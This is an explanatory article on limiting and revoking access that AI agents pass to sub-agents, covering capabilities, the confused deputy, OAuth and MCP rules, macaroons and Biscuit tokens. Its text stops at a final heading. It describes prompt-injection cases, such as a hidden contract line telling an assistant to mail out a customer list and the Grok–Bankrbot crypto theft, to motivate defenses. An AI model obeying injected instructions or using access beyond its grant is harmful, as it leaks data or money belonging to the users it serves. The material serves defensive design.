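# Delegating and revoking data access across AI sub-agents: least authority and its open problems

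## What does an agent hand over when it delegates a task?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using software tools such as a web browser, a file store or a mail account. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model that calls tools in a loop on behalf of a human user. The user states the task in ordinary language. The model produces text, and when that text contains a request to use a tool, conventional software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The software, not the model, opens files and sends messages, using whatever passwords, keys or logins its operator has supplied.

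Many systems divide a large task among several agents. The orchestrator receives the user's request and gives parts of the work to sub-agents, each with its own loop, instructions (its prompt) and tools. Sub-agents usually need data to do their work, so the orchestrator also passes on some of its access. A grant is the record of what a sub-agent may do, with which data, toward which destinations and for how long. Computer scientists worked out many of the ideas for passing on access and taking it back in the 1960s and 1970s, for computers shared by many users. Those ideas still apply, but they assume that someone can learn what a program will do by inspecting its code, which is less true of language models.

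Suppose Mara asks an assistant to write a review of one supplier and mail it to her colleague Ben. The assistant works with Mara's access, so it can read a folder of contracts, a customer database and a mail thread between Mara and another colleague, Lena, and it can send mail from Mara's account. It divides the job between an analyst sub-agent, which reads the material and writes the review, and a sender sub-agent, which mails it.

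| | People who may read it | The assistant holds | The analyst needs | The sender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract folder | Mara, Ben, Lena | read, whole folder | read, this supplier's contracts | nothing |
| Customer database | Mara, Ben | read, every record | read, records that concern this supplier | nothing |
| Mail thread | Mara, Lena | read | read | nothing |
| Outgoing mail | (not applicable) | send, any address | nothing | send one message, to Ben |
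| Finished review | unsettled | read and write | write | read |

The easiest way to build this is to give both sub-agents a copy of everything the assistant has, then tell the analyst in its prompt not to send mail and the sender in its prompt not to touch the database. The analyst's prompt makes a stray email less likely, but the analyst can still send one because the software around the model will run any tool call for which it has the login.

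Training the model to obey rules does not guarantee that it will enforce them either. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a model trained never to do something avoids it only with some probability, which shifts with the input and the surrounding context. The same prompt can yield different outputs on different runs, and nobody can prove that a model will enforce a rule every time. If a model that controls access to a resource correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can search for the remaining 1%, using optimisation methods if necessary. Christodorescu and colleagues call building provable defences on such a component "challenging—perhaps impossible".

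Security engineers have long relied on a reference monitor, which is trusted code, here outside the model, that checks every protected action before it happens. In the classic design, nobody can tamper with the monitor, no action can bypass it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) call the second condition "complete mediation" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose design principles engineers still use. They also warn that a system that remembers the result of an earlier check must update it when the access rules change, as they do when access is withdrawn. A language model is poorly suited to being the monitor because it is far too large to analyse completely and the text it processes can alter its behaviour. A few lines of code in front of the mail server can do the job by comparing each outgoing message with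 the sender's grant (one message, to Ben) and refusing any the grant doesn't cover, whatever any prompt contains.

### Permission and authority

The standard rule for how much to grant is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. The principle doesn't define a privilege, and *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a dissertation on combining programs that do not trust each other, shows that the term can be read in two quite different ways.

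Miller uses "permission" to mean a direct right to use something, and "authority" to mean everything a program can bring about, directly or through others. In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to a password file, and a program called Bob does not. But Bob may send messages to Alice, and Alice writes any text Bob requests to the file, so Bob has the authority to write to it despite lacking permission.

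The office case works the same way. The analyst has no permission to send mail, but if the sender mails any text it receives to any address supplied with it, the analyst has the authority to mail the customer database to anyone. Likewise, a sender that can ask the analyst any question has authority over the contents of all three sources, though it has no permission for any of them. The relevant rule is therefore least authority, which means that each program should hold no more authority than its task needs.

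Authority is harder to check than permission. Anyone can look up what Bob may do directly at this moment, but Miller calls a check of that kind unsafe, because it misses indirect access. What Bob can eventually bring about depends on the behaviour of every program along the way, and computing it exactly is intractable. Miller's way out is to compute something larger that surely contains it:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

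EA is the eventual authority itself. TA, the topology-only bound, comes from the diagram of who can reach whom, assuming that every program may pass along anything its connections allow. BA also accounts for the known behaviour of some programs, such as a mail gate that accepts a single address. If an unwanted access is absent from BA or TA, it is absent from EA too. TA is the cruder bound, and relying on it means rejecting many harmless arrangements. Miller defined these terms informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions, including for the bounds, in a small object-oriented calculus.

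A designer can rely on the behaviour of the mail gate because it is short, fixed code, but a language model's behaviour can be predicted only statistically. A cautious analysis therefore has to assume that every model in the diagram could pass on whatever it can reach. The analysis can tighten the bound only by using the known behaviour of the ordinary code between the models.

### Capabilities and access lists

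Systems can record who may do what with access control lists or capabilities. An access control list is attached to a resource and names the people or accounts that may use it. For example, the contract folder's list names Mara, Ben and Lena. A capability is kept by its holder, and it both names a resource and permits stated operations on it. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an unforgeable ticket that serves as "incontestable proof" that whoever presents it may access the object it names. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, the word dates from 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT used it in the design of a hypothetical operating system.

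Miller uses two Unix commands for copying a file to show why naming a file and granting access to it belong together. In "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the copying program receives two names. To open the files, it must be able to open any file the user might name, so the least authority it can work with is the user's authority over the whole file system. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the command shell opens the two files itself and gives the program two open connections, one for reading and one for writing, which are all the program needs. Unix runs both programs with all of the user's authority, but only the "cat" style could work without it. An orchestrator faces the same choice when it gives the analyst either a file name and Mara's login or a handle to that one file.

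A login of that kind gives ambient authority, which is access that a program has because of the user it runs as, without presenting a specific capability. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself if the person in front of it is worthy. The person never chooses which right to use and may not notice using one.

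Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities differ in how access can change. The common view that they are equivalent treats both as records of the same table of who can use what, with lists organized by resource and capabilities by person or program, but that table only shows access at one moment. An access list has to name its subjects, so administrators keep the subjects few and stable, which in practice means user accounts. This works for Mara, Ben and Lena but suits sub-agents badly, since an orchestrator may start one for a few seconds and never use it again, and the folder's list would need a new entry each time. Permission to change a list also usually covers the whole list, so an orchestrator that could add the analyst could add anybody. With capabilities, a holder passes on particular rights of its own without affecting anyone else's.

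The comparison with a ticket has a limit. In the systems that Miller and colleagues favour, a capability is a protected reference, which a program can pass only to programs it is already connected to. A capability that is a string of bits, such as a token sent over a network, can go wherever data can go. Anyone who obtains the string may be able to use it, unless the design adds a further check.

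### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) presents the best-known argument for capabilities through a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Later, the staff made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

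A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds that none of the obvious repairs works. The compiler cannot refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse every file in SYSX, because someone with proper access to that directory may ask for it, and because the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff granted the licence. According to Hardy, the problem arose because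 the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and the licence, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for which file.

Tymshare tried adding a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities. But some programs soon needed more than two, and other things besides files needed protection. The rule for when a program could open a file eventually took fourteen logical operators to write down. With capabilities, the compiler holds one for the statistics file and the user supplies another for the debugging output. A user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it, and so cannot direct the debugging output there.

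A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone else's purpose. Capabilities make this mistake avoidable, but not impossible. Miller and colleagues note that a program can still be tricked this way if it tries every capability it holds until one works.

### Prompt injection

The problem recurs in language models, where it is harder to solve. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in data that a model reads, and the model follows them. The Record, a news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV instructing the screening system to approve it for interview. The system may follow that instruction instead of treating it as part of the document. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as reported in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, a model does not internally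 separate data from instructions, and "there is only ever 'next token'". A token is the small unit of text that a model predicts.

Suppose the supplier hides a line in one of its contracts that says to mail the customer list to a certain address. Mara's assistant, which holds all of her access, opens the contract, takes the line for part of its task, reads the database and sends the mail. The database and the mail server both accept Mara's login, so every check succeeds. The supplier is in the same position as the user who typed the name of the billing file, because it chose the target and the assistant used Mara's authority to act on it. This is why the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends treating such attacks as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The same guidance describes the usual countermeasures, which include detecting injection attempts, training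 models to put instructions ahead of data and marking for the model which text is data. According to the guidance, all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction.

A designer also cannot simply have agents ignore instructions they find in data. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a tool's documentation is outside text that has to change what an agent does. In their example, an agent that must summarise an entry in a software project's issue tracker finds that the entry depends on another, and usefully summarises both. Such a case differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about the origin of the text they read.

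Hardy's remedy only partly works for language models. His compiler could keep two capabilities apart because fixed code used the user's capability for debugging output and the other for statistics. In an agent, the model picks the tool and the target, and injected text can sway that choice. The Record reports that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models, which is right about this half of the remedy. The other half still works, because an agent cannot misuse access that it does not hold. If the analyst reads the poisoned contract but has no capability to send mail, the reference monitor refuses the call. The supplier can still get a false statement into the review, or have the analyst copy customer names into it for the sender to deliver to Ben. A grant that limits mail to one recipient keeps those names from the supplier, but it does not make the review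 trustworthy.

### Narrowing, withdrawing and merging

The assistant holds a login for the whole customer database, but the analyst needs only the records that concern one supplier, so the access has to be attenuated. Attenuation means passing on a grant that is narrower than one's own in at least one respect and wider in none. Miller shows that passing on a reference gives the receiver, by default, a perpetual and unconditional ability to use whatever it refers to, so the giver has to place something between the receiver and the resource to restrict that use. The restriction must also survive further delegation, so that if the analyst starts a helper of its own, the helper gets no more access than the analyst had. Tokens that carry their own limits are one way to arrange this, but they leave open who decides which records concern the supplier.

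Halfway through the task, Mara may learn that a contract contained a hidden instruction, or Lena may object to the use of her mails. Either could be a reason to revoke a grant, which means withdrawing it before it would have ended by itself. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in 1975 that when an owner withdraws access to a file someone is using, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may severely disrupt their work. Sub-agents add to the difficulty, because the analyst may have passed its grant to the helper, and passages from Lena's mails may already be in the analyst's working text and in a draft of the review. Cancelling the grant prevents further reading of the thread but doesn't remove those passages.

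The finished review poses a problem even if nobody misbehaves, because it draws on the contracts, the database and the thread, and only Mara may read all three. Saltzer and Schroeder describe control over information after its release as "putting strings on information", and report that the few computer systems that attempted it in their day did so incompletely. One of them, ADEPT, tracked the secrecy level of everything that went into a file and gave all output the highest level it had met. If Mara's review carried a similar label recording who may read each source, she would be its only permitted reader, and the sender would have to refuse to send it, even though sending it is the sender's only job.

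## How do agent systems give access to sub-agents today?

Most agent systems give sub-agents access through login methods that companies already use for people and web applications. The main one is OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The user approves the request in a browser, and the program receives an access token, a string that it sends with every call. The token carries scopes, named permissions such as "read files". Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has the string.

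Developers have three common ways to handle sub-agents' access. They can pass on the user's token unchanged, give each agent its own standing account, or forbid agents from passing on access.

### Passing the user's token on

If Mara's assistant hands its token to the analyst and the sender, each of them can do everything the token allows until it expires. The log shows the same token in every entry, so if a customer record leaks, nobody can tell from the log which of the three agents read it. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, by the developer of a protocol for delegated access, each hop in such a chain either reuses the original token, which gives it too much access, or has no token and leaves no trace.

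The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's software acts as a client, and each tool or data source sits behind a server. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), the specification of 28 July, requires a client to state which server it wants a token for, and a server to refuse tokens meant for any other. A server that calls another service needs a separate token for it, and MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) bans it from forwarding the client's token. An earlier guide, MCP's *Security Best Practices* (2025), explains that a forwarded token can get around rate limits, request checks and traffic monitoring, since these may depend on which service a token is for, and that the server can no longer tell its clients apart.

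These rules stop a token for the contract folder from working at the mail server. The assistant can still pass that token to the analyst, because the token specifies which server should accept it but not which agent may present it.

Authorization is also optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's machine and exchange text directly with the client are supposed to take their credentials from the environment, which is ambient authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a study in which Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. More than 40% offered tools with no authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers they tested had at least one authentication flaw.

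### A standing account for each agent

A company can instead give the analyst and the sender their own user accounts. It can then deny the analyst access to mail, and the log shows which agent did what. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes a version of this from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents. Each agent gets an identity that others can verify cryptographically. Administrators write rules that specify which tools an agent may call, such as "gmail_find_email", and whether a person must approve the call. The software checks the rules at each call, so a change can take effect at the next one without waiting for a token to expire.

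AGNTCY calls this standing authority and contrasts it with task-bound authority, which ends when the task does. An analyst with a standing account needs access to the contracts of every supplier that anyone might ask about, even though Mara's task concerns only one. The log also records only that the analyst opened a contract, not whose request led to it.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, a recent extension to the Model Context Protocol, also ties access to the employee rather than to a particular task. An organisation's login service decides which MCP servers each employee can reach, so employees don't have to approve each server separately. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes a version in which employees inherit access from their existing groups and roles. Mara's role would give her assistant access to the same servers whether she asked for a supplier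 review or a lunch booking.

Many teams don't give each agent its own account. *Delegation Without Escalation* (Hasbini, 2026) cites a survey by the vendor Gravitee in which only 21.9% of teams treated agents as independent identities and 45.6% relied on shared credentials between agents. It also cites an audit of thirty popular open-source agent projects, which found that 93% used access keys with no scopes. Companies that sell remedies have a reason to publish such figures, but O'Reilly notes that when three agents share an account, their actions all look the same in the log.

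Separate accounts limit an agent's permissions but not its authority, because an agent can ask another with more access to act for it. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) reports that the security company AppOmni disclosed in October 2025 that this was possible in Now Assist, a set of agents from the software company ServiceNow. Agents with few privileges could find more privileged ones, enlist them and extract data. This was a finding by researchers, who did not report an actual theft.

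### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

In May 2026 an attacker stole money through two agents. Hasbini recounts that Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI, had a cryptocurrency wallet it could use through Bankrbot, an agent that carries out transactions. The attacker first sent the wallet a digital membership token, which widened Grok's permissions to include transfers and swaps. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. The translation was an instruction to Bankrbot to send the attacker three billion units of a cryptocurrency. Bankrbot carried it out, causing a loss of about $200,000. OECD.AI, which keeps a register of AI incidents, recorded the case.

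Grok was a confused deputy because it produced words that the attacker had chosen. Bankrbot acted on an order from the right account, as the database and the mail server did when the supplier's hidden line misled Mara's assistant. Hasbini finds that nothing narrowed the access or checked its scope when the instruction passed from Grok to Bankrbot. If the grant had named the permitted recipients or capped the amount, Bankrbot could have refused the transfer, whatever Grok had written. The gifted membership token is just as troubling, because it let an outsider widen an agent's access without the owner's consent.

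Connected tools can spread access much further. Hasbini reports that in 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from the Salesloft Drift integration, an add-on that many companies had linked to their own systems, to gain broad access to more than 700 customer environments.

### Asking for more access during a task

An agent often discovers partway through a task that it needs more access. In MCP, a server that receives a token without the necessary scope should refuse the call and name the scopes it requires. The client then requests a new token for those scopes plus all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other operations. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as support for long tasks that need additional privileges as new information arrives. The procedure only adds scopes. If the assistant starts by reading contracts and later needs another operation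 on the same server, its token covers both from then on, and so does any copy it gives to a sub-agent.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent give work to another. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, lets an agent pause mid-task to ask for authorization. Suppose the sender finds that it isn't allowed to mail Ben. It marks its task as waiting, the assistant does the same, and the request goes up to Mara. If she approves, the protocol doesn't define whether she has approved one message, any message to Ben, or all mail for the rest of the day. The current draft, as AGNTCY quotes it, leaves the approval's scope, validity and revocation to the agent's developer, the credential's issuer, or an extension. The draft does rule out assuming that a credential obtained this way also covers later messages in the same task.

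A2A also makes it hard to place a reference monitor between two agents. A call to an MCP tool includes the tool's name, which the monitor can compare with a grant. An A2A message has no field for the operation, and the receiving agent works out from ordinary text what the sender wants. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation in advance. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing access, since otherwise a caller could gain access to an operation by declaring it. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

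In August 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote that its authorization "is built around a person approving access in a browser", while more and more callers are agents whose user isn't present or who delegate narrower authority to sub-agents. The November roadmap of the Model Context Protocol (2026) adds that existing servers rely on pasted access keys and on long-lived tokens for renewing access. The maintainers plan to develop a standard way to handle agent identity and delegation. They aim to publish their next release on 30 March 2027, but describe the roadmap as current thinking, not a commitment.

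### Forbidding onward delegation

Some designers avoid these difficulties by preventing holders from passing access on. SPKI, an older standard for digital permissions, includes a do-not-delegate flag, and other systems cap the number of hops. If the ban works, the agent that presents a credential is the one that received it, so the audit trail is short and reliable. A hijacked analyst can't give its access to helpers, and there are fewer copies of the credential to find when someone revokes it. Hasbini adds that every hop in a long chain can pass its own check while the whole chain grants access that nobody approved, and recommends depth limits with an explicit policy for when a chain reaches them.

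Karp (2026), in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, argues that bans on delegation make systems less secure. Suppose someone who may query and update a database, but may not delegate either permission, wants to run a query with a program they only partly trust. The safe choice would be to give the program only the query permission, but the ban forbids that. They may instead share their own credential, which also lets the program update the database in their name. The log then no longer shows which of them did what, because both use the same credential. Even if the system prevents credential sharing, the person can still make requests on the program's behalf.

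Karp also objects to limits on delegation depth, because whoever sets one has to know how other organisations do their work. A three-hop limit that works today may fail when a business partner adds a security check that takes another hop. Karp would rather attach the request "Please do not delegate", ask people who override it for a reason, and use the log to see where the policy needs to change.

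The database example applies equally to agents, since an analyst that may not delegate can't give a helper read-only access either. The polite request is less reliable with agents, because Karp relies on most people wanting to follow a policy unless it stops them from doing their job. A model that treats a hidden instruction as part of its task may ignore the request, and the attacker can supply the reason for the exception. A designer who accepts Karp's example can still have the reference monitor reject every onward grant that is wider than its parent. MCP's rule against forwarding tokens is compatible with this, because it allows a server to use another service with a separate token.

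### What sub-agents inherit

OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, stops sub-agents from delegating further but otherwise gives them broad access. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) found that, by default, a new sub-agent lacks the tool for creating agents and three tools for managing sessions. It receives every other tool whatever its task, including file operations, web browsing, installed plugins and a command line. It can also fall back on its parent's login profiles. With a command line and those logins, a sub-agent can do damage without creating further agents.

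Sub-agents that hold a continuing conversation also receive the parent's chat history. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues gave the parent a rule to read out a file whenever a particular word appeared, then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. When they used the word with the sub-agent, it read out the file, though nobody had told it the rule. A correction the parent receives later doesn't reach the sub-agent's copy of the chat history.

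Giving a sub-agent a copy of its parent's memory can defeat the purpose of dividing a task. Mara's sender is safer than her analyst because it never opens the supplier's contracts. But if the assistant opens the poisoned contract and then creates the sender with a full copy of its memory, the sender starts with both the hidden instruction and a mail login.

Cai and colleagues reproduced the weaknesses with models from five other vendors and conclude that they come from the framework rather than a particular model. They showed that each weakness exists but did not measure how often attacks succeed, and they had switched on command-line access for their tests. They looked at two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, whose sub-agents start from a prompt written for their role and so inherit less. Neither framework checks tool calls against what the role requires. Cai and colleagues attribute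 the better result mostly to missing features, so it could disappear as the frameworks add features.

### Four threats and eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi compared several systems against one standard, which is that an agent whose output an attacker fully controls must still be unable to exceed the access someone explicitly delegated to it. They consider four threats:

- a confused deputy;
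- a stolen token that the attacker uses from elsewhere;
- an injected instruction that leads an agent to obtain or use permissions beyond its task;
- a compromised sub-agent that holds more access than its task needs.

From these they derive eight requirements. Every agent's access must trace back to a human grant, and each delegation may only narrow it. Credentials must work only for the agent that received them, expire soon, and use keys that rotate automatically. Revocation must promptly reach the code that enforces access. A tamper-evident log must connect every action to its chain of delegation, and infrastructure outside the model must make access decisions.

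| System | How Dantuluri and Sundi examined it | Threats its defaults stop | Requirements its defaults meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | ran it, with a scripted agent in place of a model | none | none |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | inspected the code | none | none |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | inspected the code | none | none |
| MCP authorization, 28 July 2026 | read the specification | token theft, in part | short-lived credentials; five others in part |

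LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are toolkits for building agents and are not presented as authorization systems. The result means that developers get no access checks unless they add their own. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which found that LangGraph and two other toolkits do not, by default, recheck a model's tool calls using the actual values in those calls.

The ratings for MCP are less certain. The specification only recommends short-lived tokens, but Dantuluri and Sundi count the requirement for them as met. They rate MCP again in a comparison of standards, and the two ratings differ on key changes, revocation and audit. In both ratings, MCP has no rule for narrowing access at each delegation.

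Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a reference monitor that stands between agents and tools and issues a new, narrower token at each delegation. They simulated 2,000 random delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a pairing of a tool with a resource. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions in every simulation when agents shared a token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

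The simulation used a synthetic environment and no language model, and Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. The contrast also follows largely from the set-up, since a token that covers everything can reach everything, and the 1.5 actions are exactly the subtask assigned in the simulation. Dantuluri and Sundi report that the broker also blocks confused-deputy attacks, but it can do so only when the attacker wants something outside the grant.

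## How can passed-on access be made narrower and never wider?

The simplest method is to put a small program between the sub-agent and the resource. Suppose the contract folder is an object in a program, with operations for listing, reading, writing and deleting files. Mara's assistant has a reference to the folder, but the analyst should be able to read only one supplier's contracts. The assistant creates a wrapper, a second object that keeps the reference to the folder and offers one operation, which returns a contract only if it concerns that supplier. The analyst gets a reference only to the wrapper. It can't delete files because the wrapper has no operation for that.

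The analyst can give the wrapper to a helper, or wrap it again so that the helper can read only contracts from 2026. The helper's requests then pass through both checks, and it has no reference that bypasses either. This works only if nobody can extract the references inside the wrapper, which many programming languages allow code to do. A language model that only produces tool calls can't extract them, because ordinary software holds the wrapper, but an agent with a command line on the same machine might. A carelessly designed operation can also undo the restriction, for example by returning the folder that holds a contract.

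A wrapper has to keep running for as long as the analyst works, and it handles every request. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares forwarding requests in this way with two other ways for a go-between to give a client limited access to a service. Forwarding adds delay, and the client has to trust the go-between with everything it sends and receives. The go-between can instead ask the service for a new, restricted credential, or make one itself from the credential it already has.

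### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token that carries its own restrictions, called caveats. Any holder of a macaroon can add a caveat without contacting the service that issued the token. Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, MAC(key, message), which turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short string. Nobody can recover the key from the string, or compute the string for a new text without the key.

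The service starts with a secret root key K and an identifier for the token, and computes a first signature. Each caveat then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

s₀ = MAC(K, identifier)

sᵢ = MAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The token contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the last signature. (In the full definition, each caveat has a second field, which is zero for ordinary caveats.)

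Suppose the assistant has a macaroon for the contract folder with one caveat, "folder = contracts", and the signature s₁. The assistant adds "supplier = 118" by computing s₂ from s₁, then adds "operation = read" by computing s₃ from s₂. The analyst receives the identifier, the three caveats and s₃. When the analyst makes a request, the folder service looks up K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s₃. It then tests every caveat against the request.

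To remove "operation = read", the analyst would need s₂. It has only s₃, which was computed with s₂ as the key, and it can't recover the key from s₃. If it deletes the caveat from the text but leaves s₃ in place, the value the service computes won't match s₃. It can add "operation = read or write", but it still can't write because every caveat must hold, including "operation = read".

The protection fails if the analyst sees the earlier signature. For example, if the assistant starts the analyst with a copy of its own memory, including its own macaroon, the analyst gets the wider token as well as the narrower one.

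A caveat can also require another service's approval. Suppose the assistant wants the analyst's access to depend on whether Mara's task is still open, which a task server tracks and the folder service doesn't. The assistant picks a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat. The task server can open the first copy, which comes with the condition to check. The folder service can open the second, because the assistant encrypted it with the macaroon's current signature, which the folder service can recompute. The analyst takes the first copy to the task server. If the task is still open, the server uses the new key to make a second macaroon, called a discharge, which the analyst presents with the original macaroon. The folder service opens its copy of the key and uses it to check the discharge without contacting the task server.

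A discharge can expire within seconds, so the analyst loses access soon after the task closes. Birgisson and colleagues also require the client to tie each discharge to the main macaroon, for example by hashing the two signatures together. Otherwise, a dishonest service that received the discharge could use it to satisfy the same caveat in a macaroon of its own.

Macaroons are fast because they are built from keyed hashes. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds. Signing with RSA, a public-key system, took 458 microseconds, and generating a pair of RSA keys took 54,000. Their Python version of macaroons took about 55 microseconds to add a caveat and 96 to verify a macaroon.

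The main drawback of macaroons is that checking one requires the root key, and anyone with the root key can make a macaroon with no caveats. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, describes this as "every verifier holds the minting key". If the contract folder and the mail server had to check the same macaroon, each could forge access to the other. Macaroons also have no formal standard, which Madden (2024) lists among the reasons not to use them.

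### Biscuit

Biscuit, an open-source token format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to a design note from the format's developers, reposted on RustRepo, each block of the token signs the public key of the next block, and the token carries the last private key.

The issuer writes the first block, which states the rights and contains a new public key. It signs the block with its root key and attaches the private key that matches the new public key. To narrow the token, the assistant writes a second block with a restriction and another new public key, and signs it with the attached private key. It then destroys that private key and attaches the one that matches the second block's public key. The analyst can add a third block, but it can't remove the second, because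 that would take the private key the assistant destroyed. Adding blocks can't widen access, since a request must pass the checks in every block.

Under Biscuit's specification, a verifier needs only the issuer's public key. The folder, the database and the mail server could therefore all check the same token, and none of them could issue one. However, each needs software that can evaluate Biscuit's restrictions, which are written in a variant of the logic language Datalog.

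A holder can also seal a Biscuit so that nobody can add more blocks. According to the documentation of a Biscuit library on Hackage, a sealed token ends with a signature instead of a private key. A sealed token can still be copied but not narrowed, so an analyst holding one can give a helper all of the token's access or none, which is the problem Karp found with bans on delegation.

### Asking the issuer for a narrower token

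With OAuth token exchange, only the authorization server issues tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program sends its token to that server and asks for a different one. Mara's assistant would make two exchanges, one for the analyst's token and one for the sender's. If the analyst needed a helper, someone would have to request a third token from the server.

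A sub-agent can't widen its own access this way because it never writes a token. But whether the new token is narrower depends on the server's policy. An earlier draft of the standard, by Jones, says the new token might be more narrowly scoped or "an entirely different kind of token", and it doesn't cover the meaning or security of the tokens. A badly configured server could issue a wider token, and a service that receives it has no standard way to compare it with the old one.

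Dantuluri and Sundi's broker uses this method with stricter rules. It refuses any exchange that would widen access, and it lets only the agent named in a token delegate from that token. Dantuluri and Sundi tried eleven attacks on the design, including removing a restriction, delegating someone else's token and using a token derived from a revoked one. All failed, and the broker accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Issuing a new token took about 5.4 microseconds on a laptop, though a real exchange would add the time of a network request.

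### Narrowing with or without the issuer

The extra request matters less for agents than for most software, since a model often takes seconds to respond. Depending on the server is a bigger problem, because nobody can delegate when it is unavailable. This dependence is also awkward when agents belong to different organisations or lose their connection. An assistant with a macaroon or a Biscuit can keep delegating in all these cases.

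Narrowing through the issuer leaves better records than offline narrowing, because the issuer can record every delegation when it happens, including those that nobody ever uses. With offline narrowing, the assistant could create a hundred tokens, and a service would see only those presented to it. A macaroon shows its restrictions but not who added them, and Biscuit's throwaway keys don't identify anyone either. OAuth tokens can record the chain of programs acting for a user, but *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) reports that systems represent these chains inconsistently.

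Neither method prevents theft by itself. Unless the token is tied to its holder, a thief can use it as it is, without contacting the issuer. With offline narrowing, the analyst can easily limit the damage. Before each request, it can make a copy of its token that works for only a few seconds and only for that operation, and send the copy instead, so anyone who intercepts it can do very little with it.

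To revoke access, an issuer can look up the tokens it has made and refuse further exchanges. Tokens already in use may keep working until they expire if services check them without asking the issuer. The issuer has no list of the tokens that a holder derives offline, so services have to rely on short lifetimes, discharges from another service or their own records. For example, a service that stores each macaroon's root key in a database can delete the key to disable the original macaroon and everything derived from it. This would cut off both the analyst and the sender if their macaroons came from the same original.

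An organisation that runs all its agents on its own systems has little reason to avoid contacting the issuing server, because it can keep the server nearby and benefits from the records. Offline narrowing is more useful when an agent delegates across organisations, or delegates so often that the server becomes a bottleneck.

### Binding a token to its holder

A token can include its holder's public key, so that a service accepts it only with a signature from the matching private key. In DPoP, an OAuth standard, the holder signs a short proof for each request, which a thief who has copied only the token can't do. Macaroons can require the same kind of proof with a caveat that names the key. Binding a token to a key is especially useful for agents because their tokens may appear in a model's input, a tool's output or a message to another agent, where other programs can read them.

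The private key has to stay out of those places, so the software around the model should hold it. This doesn't help if the model is following hidden instructions, because the software still signs the hijacked analyst's request for a contract. The analyst can also make requests on behalf of any program that asks it to, which is why binding limits permission more than authority. The protection also depends on how well the holder's identity is checked. In Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, a stolen token still worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

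If a token is bound to the assistant's key, the assistant can't delegate access by forwarding the token to the analyst, because the analyst doesn't have the assistant's private key. Someone has to make a new token that names the analyst's key, which creates a chance to narrow the access and a record of who received it.

### A proposed token for agents

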